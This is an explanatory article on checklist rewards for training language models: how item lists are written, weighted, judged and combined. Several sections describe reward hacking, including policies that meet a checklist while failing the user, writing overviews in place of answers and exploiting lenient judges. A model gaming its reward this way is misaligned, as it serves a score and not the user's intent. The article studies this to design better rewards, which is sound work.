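# Task-specific checklists as reward signals, and how a model can satisfy the checklist but not the user

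## What a checklist reward is and what it stands in for

A checklist reward is a score used to train a language model on open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. A person or, more often, another language model writes a list of requirements for each task. A judge model decides which requirements an answer meets, a formula combines the verdicts into one number, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many papers call the list a rubric, a term that the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces to educational measurement. Here "checklist" means the same thing, a list written for one task. Each requirement is called an item and is usually a yes/no question, often with a weight.

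A checklist reward stands in for whether the answer achieves the user's intent, meaning what the user wanted, including what they left unstated. Nobody can compute this directly.

Some tasks need no such stand-in. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run the code against test cases. Training on these signals has worked well, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that most real-world reasoning has no answer a program could verify. A reply to a patient's question has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe, and no short program can check for all of those qualities. Gunjal and colleagues treat the automatic test as a special case of a checklist, with a single item of weight 1 and a program in place of the judge. Longer checklists can score answers that succeed in some respects and fail in others.

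The policy is the language model being trained. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high rewards become more probable. Preference training takes two answers to the same request, labels one as better, and makes the policy more likely to produce the better one relative to the other. A checklist can serve both methods, since its score can be used as a reward or to decide which of two answers is better.

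Before checklists, developers had two common ways of scoring open-ended answers. They could train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, or ask a judge for one overall grade. Reward models need many human comparisons and tend to favor surface features such as length and formatting. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how a single overall grade can fail. The task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and a judge without a checklist gave 100 points out of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string with scraps of several languages. When the judge had to check whether the text was in Spanish and whether it translated the sentence accurately and completely, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0. This is one hand-picked case, but it shows the appeal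 of a checklist, which specifies what the judge has to look at.

### From evaluation to reward

Researchers first used checklists to grade finished models. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 instructions down into 2,250 yes/no questions. For the harder half, one subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second checked them. One of these instructions asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions, and if even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about length is "no". A model's score is the share of questions answered "yes". When three experts graded the same answers both ways, they agreed with one another more often on the checklist than on an overall mark from 1 to 5, especially for complicated instructions. The questions in the easier half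 are less precise. One asks whether a questionnaire is "helpful" for hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues concede that people struggle to agree on what that means.

TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the checklist directly from the instruction. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CheckEval*, report that yes/no items raised average agreement among 12 judge models by 0.45 and tracked human judgments well. But Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found that it helped to use checklists for only some questions. So checklists don't improve every judgment, even when they are used only for evaluation and not for training.

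In 2025, checklists moved from measuring answers to serving as a training reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, which its developers believed was the first use of checklists in this kind of training. Gunjal and colleagues published their own version at about the same time. When a checklist is used only for evaluation, the model writes its answers without any pressure to satisfy it. In training, the checklist has to withstand that pressure, because it determines which answers the model will write more of.

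### An invented example

Suppose a user wants an email asking their landlord to repair the heating before a visit on Friday. The example and its numbers are invented. A model writes the five checklist items below and weights them by importance, and the policy produces two candidate emails. Email A asks plainly for the repair but has no subject line. Email B is a friendly note that never asks for the repair. It mentions that the heating has been off since Monday and that guests are coming on Friday, and it ends with kind regards.

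| Item | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the heating | 100 | yes | yes |
| Mentions Friday | 80 | yes | yes |
| Is polite | 60 | yes | yes |
| Is under 120 words | 40 | yes | yes |
| Has a subject line | 20 | no | yes |
| Checklist score | 300 | 280/300 = 0.93 | 300/300 = 1.0 |

The checklist score here is the weight of the items that the email meets, divided by the total weight of all items, and the useless email gets the highest score. The rule that turns verdicts into a score is called the aggregation, and it is usually a weighted sum like this one.

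The list's most obvious fault is that it omits the request itself. Each item is reasonable and easy to check, but the checklist is incomplete because an email can satisfy every item and still fail the user. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* makes completeness part of its definition of a checklist, under which an answer is acceptable if and only if it earns a "yes" on every item. This is a demanding condition, and not every list called a checklist meets it. The landlord list has a second gap. Most of its items are presence items, which an answer satisfies by including something. Without an absence item such as "makes no false claim about the lease", which rewards the email for leaving something out, an invented legal threat does not lower the score.

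Adding the missing item, "asks the landlord to repair the heating before Friday", with a weight of 100 raises email A to 380/400, or 0.95, and lowers email B to 300/400, or 0.75. The ranking is right again if the judge reads carefully. But a lenient judge may reason that a tenant who mentions broken heating obviously wants a repair, and credit the item anyway, which returns email B to 1.0. Marking an unmet item as met is judge error, and a better checklist does not fix it.

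Even if the judge scores every item correctly, combining the scores can still produce the wrong ranking. Suppose an angry tenant writes email C, which rudely demands the repair before Friday, in 150 words and with no subject line. It meets the three items on the heating, the day and the request, and scores 280/400, or 0.70. The note that never asks for anything scores 0.75. Courtesy, brevity and a subject line are together worth 120 points, more than the request, even though the request decides whether the radiators get fixed. One could give the request more weight, but somebody has to know in advance how much. Gunjal and colleagues, who trained models with fixed weighted sums, call them brittle and difficult to tune.

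These flaws matter mainly because training searches over many answers. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, so one pass over their 20,000 medical prompts yields 320,000 answers. The algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the rest of their group. Where the checklist omits something, the judge misreads an answer, or the sum lets points on one item offset a failure on another, some sampled answers will benefit and be reinforced, without any intent to cheat.

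On the original five items, a complete email with both the request and a subject line also scores 1.0, so the checklist does not favour the empty note over that email. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, in which a reward maps many different behaviours to the same number and optimisation tends towards whichever is easiest to produce. Whether a policy drifts to the empty note therefore depends on what it already writes and which outputs are easiest for it to produce, as well as on the checklist.

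### Reward hacking

The general name for this problem is reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. For example, a policy that always writes email B scores higher on the proxy than one that always writes email A, but lower on the true reward.

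Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three rooms matter equally and the designer forgets to reward the kitchen, the omission is harmless, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is truly worse. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less, so the proxy is hackable. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe as long as everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. The landlord list breaks this rule, since the missing request matters more than the subject line. In a second version of the example, the proxy includes every room but counts each as 1, when they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom then scores 2 against 1 for the kitchen, although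 it is worth 2.5 against 3. Email B scores higher than email C for the same reason.

The main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a proxy and a true reward are safe from hacking only if one of them is constant, meaning that it ranks all policies as equal. Over a finite set of policies, useful safe pairs do exist. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is deliberately strict, since a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never move from the better policy to the worse one. The theorem therefore shows that a checklist can go wrong, but experiments are needed to measure how often and by how much.

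The classic experiment predates checklist rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as training increases a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

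For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions) and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and any optimisation beyond that point makes the answers worse by the gold standard. More training data for the proxy raised the gold score and lessened the decline, and larger proxies also reached better gold scores. A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner: with 1.2 and with 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

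Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. Both results are weaker because the gold score comes from a model instead of a human.

Papers use different terms. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves "overoptimization" for the regime in which the true reward strictly falls as the proxy rises. For checklists, it makes sense to also count it as reward hacking when the score rises and quality stays the same, because the user gains nothing in either case. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), reward hacking often reflects a system that optimises the objective exactly as specified, rather than a malfunction, and so it exposes the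 difference between the specification and what its designers meant.

Part of the hope behind checklist rewards was that explicit items, which anyone can read, would be harder to exploit than an opaque network like Gao and colleagues' proxy. But in the first experiments with Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses two comparisons to find out where such failures come from. In the first, stronger reference judges that take no part in training apply the same checklists. If they reject an item that the training judge credited, the fault lies with the training judge. In the second, strong judges choose between two answers without seeing the checklist. If they prefer the answer with the lower checklist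 score, even when strong judges did the scoring, the checklist itself is more likely at fault. The reference judges are language models too, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat their verdicts as better evidence than the training judge's, not as ground truth.

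## How a checklist is written for each task

A language model writes most checklists used in training, because each of tens of thousands of tasks needs its own list. The methods differ mainly in the input to this model, called the generator. The input may be the user's instruction alone, or the instruction with a range of answers, a reference answer, or a better and a worse answer. Some developers also build lists from records of tool use, or revise the lists during training.

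Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained with a single checklist for all tasks did worse than policies trained with task-specific ones. The single list, which would take less work to write, had four general items, including whether the response is concise and whether its information is correct. They attribute the result to general items missing what a particular prompt requires and how answers to it tend to go wrong.

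### Desired properties

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* lists four properties that a checklist should have. It defines an answer as acceptable only if it meets every item, so the checklist must be comprehensive, covering most of the aspects of quality that matter, and natural, meaning that its items follow from the instruction. Items should also be objective, which makes them easier to check automatically, and atomic, meaning that each tests a single aspect. The developers wanted these last two properties because they make items easier to judge, and in reinforcement learning, rewarding a bad answer often does more harm than failing to reward a good one.

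In the landlord example, "is under 120 words" is objective and atomic, but it is natural only if the user wanted a short email. "Is polite" is natural enough in an email to a landlord, but it is less objective because two judges may disagree about whether a curt sentence is polite.

Gunjal and colleagues add that each item should be self-contained, so that a judge without specialist knowledge can apply it. For example, an item should name the specific scan instead of saying "Names the best scan", which requires the judge to know which scan is best. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also want a checklist to produce similar scores when three or more graders use it, and to separate better answers from worse ones.

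### Writing from the instruction alone

The simplest method is to give a model the instruction and ask for a checklist, as TICK does. This takes little compute, and the items tend to be natural because the generator has only the instruction to draw on. But the list may only repeat the instruction in pieces. For the landlord email, it would probably include the repair and the deadline, but it could easily leave out when the tenant will be home to let someone in. Li and colleagues also describe "rubric drift", in which items written without an answer to refer to become generic, mention things the generator made up, or stop matching what real answers look like.

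*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) keeps the instruction as the only input but makes the generator reason before it writes any items. The generator works out what the user wants delivered, which explicit requirements are binding, and what a competent reader would expect even if the instruction doesn't state it. It also considers how an answer could look relevant but still fail, like the friendly note that never asks for the repair. Each item is either a hard rule, which an answer must follow to be acceptable, or a principle, which an answer can satisfy to some degree.

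The generator keeps an item only if it follows from the instruction or the type of task and if good answers that differ in substance can all meet it. The item must also remain useful for unseen answers, describe a condition of success or failure, and not duplicate another item.

### Collecting candidate answers first

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduced the candidate-based method, which instead defines a requirement as anything in the instruction whose absence makes an answer fail. The developers first have models write several answers of varying quality. A larger model then reads the instruction and the answers, writes a checklist of all the ways an answer might fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. If one of the candidate emails omits the request for the repair, the larger model can use that omission as the basis for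 a checklist item.

The developers used this method to build WildChecklists, a dataset of 130,000 instructions with a checklist for each. The instructions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, wrote the candidate answers, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the checklists. When a short program can check an item exactly, such as whether a given word appears, the dataset includes that program.

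One list answers a question about how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. It has five items:

- the text explains the effect (weight 100)
- it has a logical flow (90)
- it covers several ways in which dyspraxia matters (80)
- it contains nothing irrelevant (75)
- it is concise (75)

Three of the five checklist items would suit almost any essay. No item separately covers whether the claims about dyspraxia are true, so a judge would have to interpret "explains" as requiring accuracy.

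The developers also added one item by hand to every checklist to stop the policy from writing overviews instead of responses. This item carries the maximum weight of 100 and requires an answer to address the request directly, avoid excessive or off-topic material, and match the tone of the context. It combines several conditions and leaves the judge to decide what counts as excessive, so it is neither atomic nor very objective.

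### Direct against candidate-based lists

To compare the two methods, the developers generated both kinds of checklist for all 500 instructions in InFoBench. They themselves rated the checklists for the first 50 instructions in the benchmark's easier half. GPT-4o rated all the checklists without being told which method had produced each one.

| Property | Manual, direct | Manual, candidate-based | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, candidate-based |
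|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Objectivity | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Naturalness | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

The largest difference in the manual check is in atomicity, where the candidate-based lists lead by 22 points. GPT-4o rated nearly every item in both kinds of list as atomic, so its scores show almost no difference. On comprehensiveness, the two checks favor different methods. The developers write that the direction of the results is consistent, but this is true only of the other three properties. The manual check covered only easier instructions, so it is unclear from the data whether the reversal comes from the sample or the rater. The overall preference in the manual check is 28 lists to 19, a margin that could easily arise by chance.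 GPT-4o's overall preference is in the same direction and is based on ten times as many lists.

For a reward, it matters more whether the lists train a better policy. The developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with each kind of list and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks. IFEval mostly measures whether answers follow format rules. For FollowBench, the table gives the hard satisfaction rate, which counts an answer only if it meets every constraint in the instruction.

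| Benchmark | Before training | Direct lists | Candidate-based lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average | 77.3 | 76.9 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

Candidate-based lists did 2.5 points better than direct lists on FollowBench and slightly better on IFEval, though the developers warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise. On InFoBench, both kinds of list raised the score by about six points. Direct lists may have done as well there because InFoBench's questions resemble them. The developers' conclusion that candidate-based lists are crucial to making their method work is stronger than the InFoBench result supports.

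The paper offers two possible explanations for the advantage of candidate-based lists. They may be more detailed and objective. Or they may give the policy more new information, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and a list that restates the instruction adds little. Either way, the method depends on the candidates containing the mistakes that matter. Four small models will make many common mistakes, but a policy can develop others during training that none of them made.

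### Writing from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues give the generator the question and a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. They tell the generator that the reference is ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, and ask for 7 to 20 items, depending on the question's complexity. Each item has a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight and one of four categories. Essential items are facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid, Important items concern reasoning and completeness, Optional items are welcome extras, and Pitfall items describe common mistakes.

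GPT-4o wrote the lists for the medical questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them for a second set of about 20,000 science questions. The lists average 7.5 items in both sets, so the models mostly wrote close to the minimum number.

One of the medical questions concerns a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg with metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. From this, the generator wrote the following list, slightly shortened here:

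| Item | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains that the first dose is only a partial correction, to avoid overcorrection | Important | 4 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 before giving the lower dose | Important | 3 |
| May mention that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
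| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values | Important | 3 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection if the full amount is given | Pitfall | −1 |

The 150 mEq figure in the second item comes from the reference answer. A judge with no medical training can check for that figure, whereas a generator without the reference might have written only "a safe dose". But the item also makes the checklist depend on the reference being right, and an answer that justified a different cautious dose would fail an Essential item.

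The other items are weaker. The first and the fourth overlap, so an answer can earn credit twice for one multiplication. The item on patient data combines four values, although the formula uses only the weight, and an answer can meet most of it by repeating numbers from the question. "May mention" is not a requirement, so it is unclear how a judge should score an answer that leaves the point out.

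The pitfall has a more serious fault, which is that it describes the mistake itself. Gunjal and colleagues explain that they word their pitfalls positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so that meeting them adds to the score. If a judge took this one literally and it had a positive weight, an answer that ignored the danger would score higher. Even with the wording repaired, it would be a presence item, requiring only that the answer mention a risk. Nothing on the list penalises a false statement. The generator's instructions help explain this, since they require every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends".

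A reference answer can also contain too little to guide the checklist. For one chemistry question, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The checklist has seven items, so most come from the question and the generator's own knowledge. The question contains the word "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the generator copied it into an Important item that requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers work.

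References still helped in training. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark with checklists written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 other prompts from it, with a language model judging the answers. The policy trained with checklists written from references scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for checklists written without them and 34.8% for the physicians' own. Policies trained with checklists from six generators that worked without references scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, so giving the generator a reference made at least as much difference as the choice of generator.

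When a task has no reference answer, a model can write one. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) uses a synthesised answer as a pseudo-reference and has a model write at least five yes/no checklist items from it. This method can be used for any prompt, but an error in the pseudo-reference can carry over into the items.

### Contrasting better and worse answers

A reference answer shows what a good response contains, but not which parts make it better than a poor one. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the generator at least two answers and their ranking, and has it write items that explain the preference. The generator writes hard rules for explicit requirements in the prompt and principles for broader qualities such as sound reasoning.

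The same model then uses its checklist to judge the answers. Liu and colleagues discard the checklist if it leads to the wrong choice in more than half of the pairs, and they also drop any pair that the model gets wrong. When there are only two answers, they keep the checklist if it reproduces the known preference. They then train a smaller model on the checklists they kept, so that it can write a checklist from the instruction alone.

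This filter removes lists that mislead the judge, but it doesn't test whether a list is comprehensive. A list with one decisive item can pass, and so can an irrelevant list if the judge would have picked the right answer without it. The preferences also vary in quality. In one source, programs check whether an answer satisfies the instruction. For the science and medical data, reward models chose the best and worst answers, so a reward model's bias toward long or heavily formatted text could end up in the checklist as a principle.

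Liu and colleagues tested their trained 8-billion-parameter generator and judge on benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The trained system scored an average of 70.1, compared with 57.7 for an untrained model of the same size that wrote and applied its own checklists. Since they trained both the generator and the judge, the gain can't be credited to the checklists alone.

A checklist written by comparing answers can also miss requirements that both answers meet. Suppose both landlord emails ask for the repair, and only the better one has a subject line. A generator that looks only for differences will write an item about the subject line and none about the repair request. A policy trained on that list could stop asking for the repair without losing any points. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* writes its lists without looking at answers, partly so that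 they can include requirements that every acceptable answer meets.

*QUBRIC* (2026) addresses the same gap by changing the prompt. The generator compares a stronger answer from a teacher model with a weaker one from the policy. It writes items for the stronger answer's advantages and the weaker one's flaws, and treats anything in both answers as probably essential. This would keep the request on the landlord list, but it could also turn a habit the two models share into a requirement.

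In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the generator proposes two to six items that the preferred answer satisfies strictly more than the rejected one, and it must output an explanation of how each item accounts for the preference. A model also writes extra answers that look plausible to a casual reader but are worse in at least one substantive way. These help because training rewards this kind of answer, which looks right to an inattentive judge, and ordinary pairs may not include any.

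### Combining methods at scale

RubricHub puts several of these ideas together and applies them to about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Li and colleagues build each list in three stages, going from coarse to fine:

1. A model reads the question, a reference response and a set of principles for good checklists, and writes a first list.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do this in parallel. Another prompt merges their lists, so that the blind spots of one model matter less.
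3. A model compares two high-scoring responses and adds stricter items to tell an excellent response from an exceptional one. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles a particular edge case efficiently.

The third stage exists because good models learn nothing more from a list they can easily complete. Even a 235-billion-parameter model averages only about 0.6 on the final lists.

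Checklists for medical and writing questions have more than 30 items on average, although Li and colleagues recommend between 3 and 25 in their own principles. The lists are this long partly because the merging rule combines two items only if their meaning is identical. In the prompt's example, "code compiles" and "code compiles without warnings" stay separate, so a program that compiles without warnings gets credit twice for compiling.

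Li and colleagues measured what each stage adds by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the medical lists. When a single model wrote the lists from a plain prompt, the policy scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the principles and the reference response raised the score to 63.8, merging lists from several models raised it to 65.0, and adding the stricter items raised it to 66.2. They also wrote new checklists for the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues, which raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. The questions were the same, so the lists must account for the difference, but the new lists were written with much newer models as well as a different method.

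### Lists by experts

For HealthBench, physicians wrote a separate checklist for each of 5,000 clinical conversations. The benchmark has about 48,000 items, roughly ten per conversation. A physician can include a danger that the patient didn't ask about and that no sample answer mentioned. Checklists written by physicians are expensive, so Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use generated ones.

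*RubricRAG* (2026) tested whether checklists written for a specific question work better than general ones. It compared checklists by human experts at several levels of detail, measuring how often each kind favored a good, human-written response over a bad one that a model had written to fit randomly chosen checklists. The question-specific checklists favored the good response more often than the more general ones did. *RubricRAG* also tries to produce checklists for new questions by retrieving the experts' checklists for other questions and using them to guide the generator.

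### How the properties conflict

No method can maximise all the desired properties together, because improving one often weakens another.

A comprehensive checklist has to cover needs that the user didn't state, which the instruction implies less clearly. In a RubricHub example, a patient whose cast has recently come off asks why one foot turns red when it touches the floor. The checklist gives 10 points for the explanation, 10 for listing warning signs that need urgent care, 9 for advising the patient to tell the surgeon, and 5 for suggesting safe self-care. Most patients would want the warning signs. The self-care advice is harder to infer from a question that begins with "why", but a short, correct answer loses points for leaving it out.

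Making a checklist comprehensive also conflicts with keeping it short. *CDRRM* (2026), another contrast-based method, prompts the generator to use as few rules as possible to distinguish two answers. This keeps out unnecessary rules, but the generator may also omit relevant ones once a single rule separates the pair.

Atomic items are easier to judge, but splitting a requirement can lose the connection between its parts. "Asks the landlord to repair the heating before Friday" could become three items: asks for a repair, mentions the heating and mentions Friday. An email that asks the landlord to repair a tap, complains about the heating and says the tenant will be away on Friday would meet all three.

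The prompts differ most clearly in how concrete an item should be. *CDRRM* forbids names, numbers and sentences taken from a particular answer unless the instruction requires them, so that the rules apply to other answers too. *QUBRIC* instead calls for each item to contain every detail the judge needs. The bicarbonate list also takes this approach, specifying 150 mEq. More specific items require less knowledge from a weak judge, but they are more likely to rule out good answers that the generator didn't foresee.

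Requiring checklist items to be objective favors qualities that are easy to verify. Whether an answer contains a warning is easier to establish than whether everything in it is true. Li and colleagues tried adding penalty items to their lists and found that the policy scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without them. They attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy on negative items, and they left such items out. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference in score when they removed the pitfall items from their lists, and suggest that a model has trouble anticipating the mistakes that matter. Both results favor lists made up mostly of items that reward the presence of something, which are easier to write and judge but leave false or harmful additions unpenalized.

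### Assigning weights

In nearly all of these methods, the model that writes the items also assigns their weights. WildChecklists uses a scale of 0 to 100. RubricHub uses 0 to 10 and keeps the higher weight when it merges two identical items. *Support Vector Rubrics* labels each item as critical, major or minor. Methods that distinguish hard rules from principles use an item's type to show its importance.

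Gunjal and colleagues' generator gives each item both a number and a category, but they ignored the number when training with a weighted sum. Instead, they weighted Essential items at 1.0, Important items at 0.7, Optional items at 0.3 and Pitfalls at 0.9. On the bicarbonate list, this gives the formula and the recommended dose the same weight, although a patient would care far more about the dose.

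It is unclear how much the weights help. In a test on HealthBench, a policy trained on checklists without the category labels scored 38.8%, slightly higher than the 37.2% for a policy trained with them. Gunjal and colleagues consider the labels' effect minimal. Keeping only the Essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important items contributed something.

One reason may be that generators use only part of the scale. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* prints three of its lists with their weights, and no item is weighted below 75, although the scale starts at 0. In the list about dyspraxia, being concise has three quarters of the weight of explaining what the user asked about.

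## How answers are scored and the score is used in training

Turning a finished checklist into a change in the policy involves several choices, starting with the form of the judge's verdict.

### Judging one item

The simplest verdict is yes or no. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses yes-or-no verdicts to train Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow instructions. The judge receives the instruction, the answer and one checklist question, and must output only "yes" or "no".

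*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* asks the judge for a number from 0 to 100 instead. The judge's prompt illustrates the scale with an example in which a user requests a vegan substitute for meat and a factually detailed, humorous justification for it. On the item about factual detail, an answer full of facts about mushrooms earns 100 even though it isn't funny, and a joke without facts earns 0.

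A numerical score can show that an answer partly meets an item. The friendly note to the landlord never asks for a repair but makes the need fairly obvious, so a judge could give it 40 on the item about the request, whereas a yes/no judge has to mark the item as met or unmet. But the prompt doesn't make fully clear what a 40 means. Its explanation for the score in the 25-point example relies on an objection to a claim that most kids love mushrooms, which the example doesn't contain. The prompt also starts with the question of whether the answer satisfies the instruction as a whole and ends with a direction to ignore everything except the item, so the judge's general impression may affect the number.

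Both methods call the judge separately for each item. This keeps every question narrow, but the number of calls grows with the length of the list. Gunjal and colleagues use 16 answers per prompt and 7.5 items per list. At that size, judging items one by one takes about 120 calls per prompt, while judging the whole list at once takes 16. A single call can still return a separate verdict for each item, but because all the verdicts come from one reading of the answer, a misreading is more likely to affect several of them.

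### Averaging repeated verdicts

A judge that samples its output at random can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* therefore samples 25 numbers for each item and takes their mean. With five items, that makes 250 numbers for one pair of answers. Its developers also tried smaller samples, and recorded how long the judging took on a machine with eight H100 processors:

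| Numbers sampled per item | Hours of judging |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Training the policy on the finished scores took about three hours, so the judge accounts for nearly all the computing time. On IFEval and InFoBench, the trained models did about equally well with all four sample sizes. With fewer than 25 samples, the gains on FollowBench were less consistent, and performance dropped significantly on content and situation constraints. The developers suggest that a noisy score is usually good enough, and that a steadier one helps a model learn difficult or ambiguous constraints.

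Repeated yes/no verdicts can work similarly. Dash and colleagues describe a version that credits an item if the share of "yes" votes reaches a threshold. In their experiments with a separate judge model, however, they use one vote per item.

Averaging removes only random error. Suppose that in 23 of 25 readings, a judge wrongly credits the friendly note with asking for a repair. The average is 0.92, and more readings would only make the wrong verdict more stable. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, lists this kind of mistake, treating implicit content as explicit, among the recurring failures that policies exploit.

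### Programs for countable requirements

Language models are unreliable at counting letters or checking for particular characters, but a short program can do both exactly. For WildChecklists, a model reads each item and decides whether to write a Python function to check it. The prompt tells the model to write code only if it is completely sure the code checks the requirement exactly, and to leave everything else to a "human collaborator". The pipeline has no human collaborator, and the judge handles those items.

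One of the prompt's examples asks whether a text contains any Arabic. It gets a program that looks for characters in Unicode's Arabic ranges. Another example asks whether a history course includes two mid-term exams and a final. It gets no program, because an answer could describe the exams in many ways.

When a checklist item has a program to check it, the program returns 0 or 100, and the pipeline averages this with the judge's score, so even an exact check determines only half of the item's score. If an email has a 120-word limit and runs to 130, the program returns 0, but a judge that miscounts and gives 90 raises the item's score to 45. Averaging can also help when the program is too lenient. In the Spanish translation example, the program gave the garbled string 100, and only the judge's 0 brought the score down, to 50.

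The developers tested each component by removing it. The table gives the hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench for policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, overall and for two types of constraint.

| Training signal | Overall | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Both | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

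Combining programs with the judge gave the best overall result. Strangely, compared with the judge alone, it lowered the result on format, which programs can check, and raised the result on content by 11 points, although programs mostly can't check content. When training started from the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, adding programs lowered the overall rate from 55.3 to 51.7. So checking some items exactly does not reliably produce a better policy.

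### The weighted sum

Let $c_j$ be the verdict on item $j$, with 1 for met and 0 for not met, and let $w_j$ be the item's weight. For a list of $k$ items, Gunjal and colleagues define the checklist score as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

This calculation produced the scores for the landlord emails. A verdict can also fall between 0 and 1, such as when the judge gives a number out of 100. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short lists on the same scale. Dash and colleagues give every item the same weight, so their score is the share of items met.

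Negative weights need a different rule, because with them the formula above can give scores over 1. For example, the weights in the landlord list, with the request included, add up to 400. If we add an item with a weight of −100 for threatening the landlord with an invented lease clause, the formula divides by 300, and an email that earns 380 points and makes no threat scores 1.27.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe two ways around this. HealthBench subtracts the penalty from the numerator but counts only positive points in the denominator. The second method is to reword the item as "does not threaten the landlord with an invented clause" and give it a weight of +100, which is how they fit HealthBench's penalties into their own scoring. The blank email in the table earns credit only for being under 120 words and, under the second method, for containing no threat.

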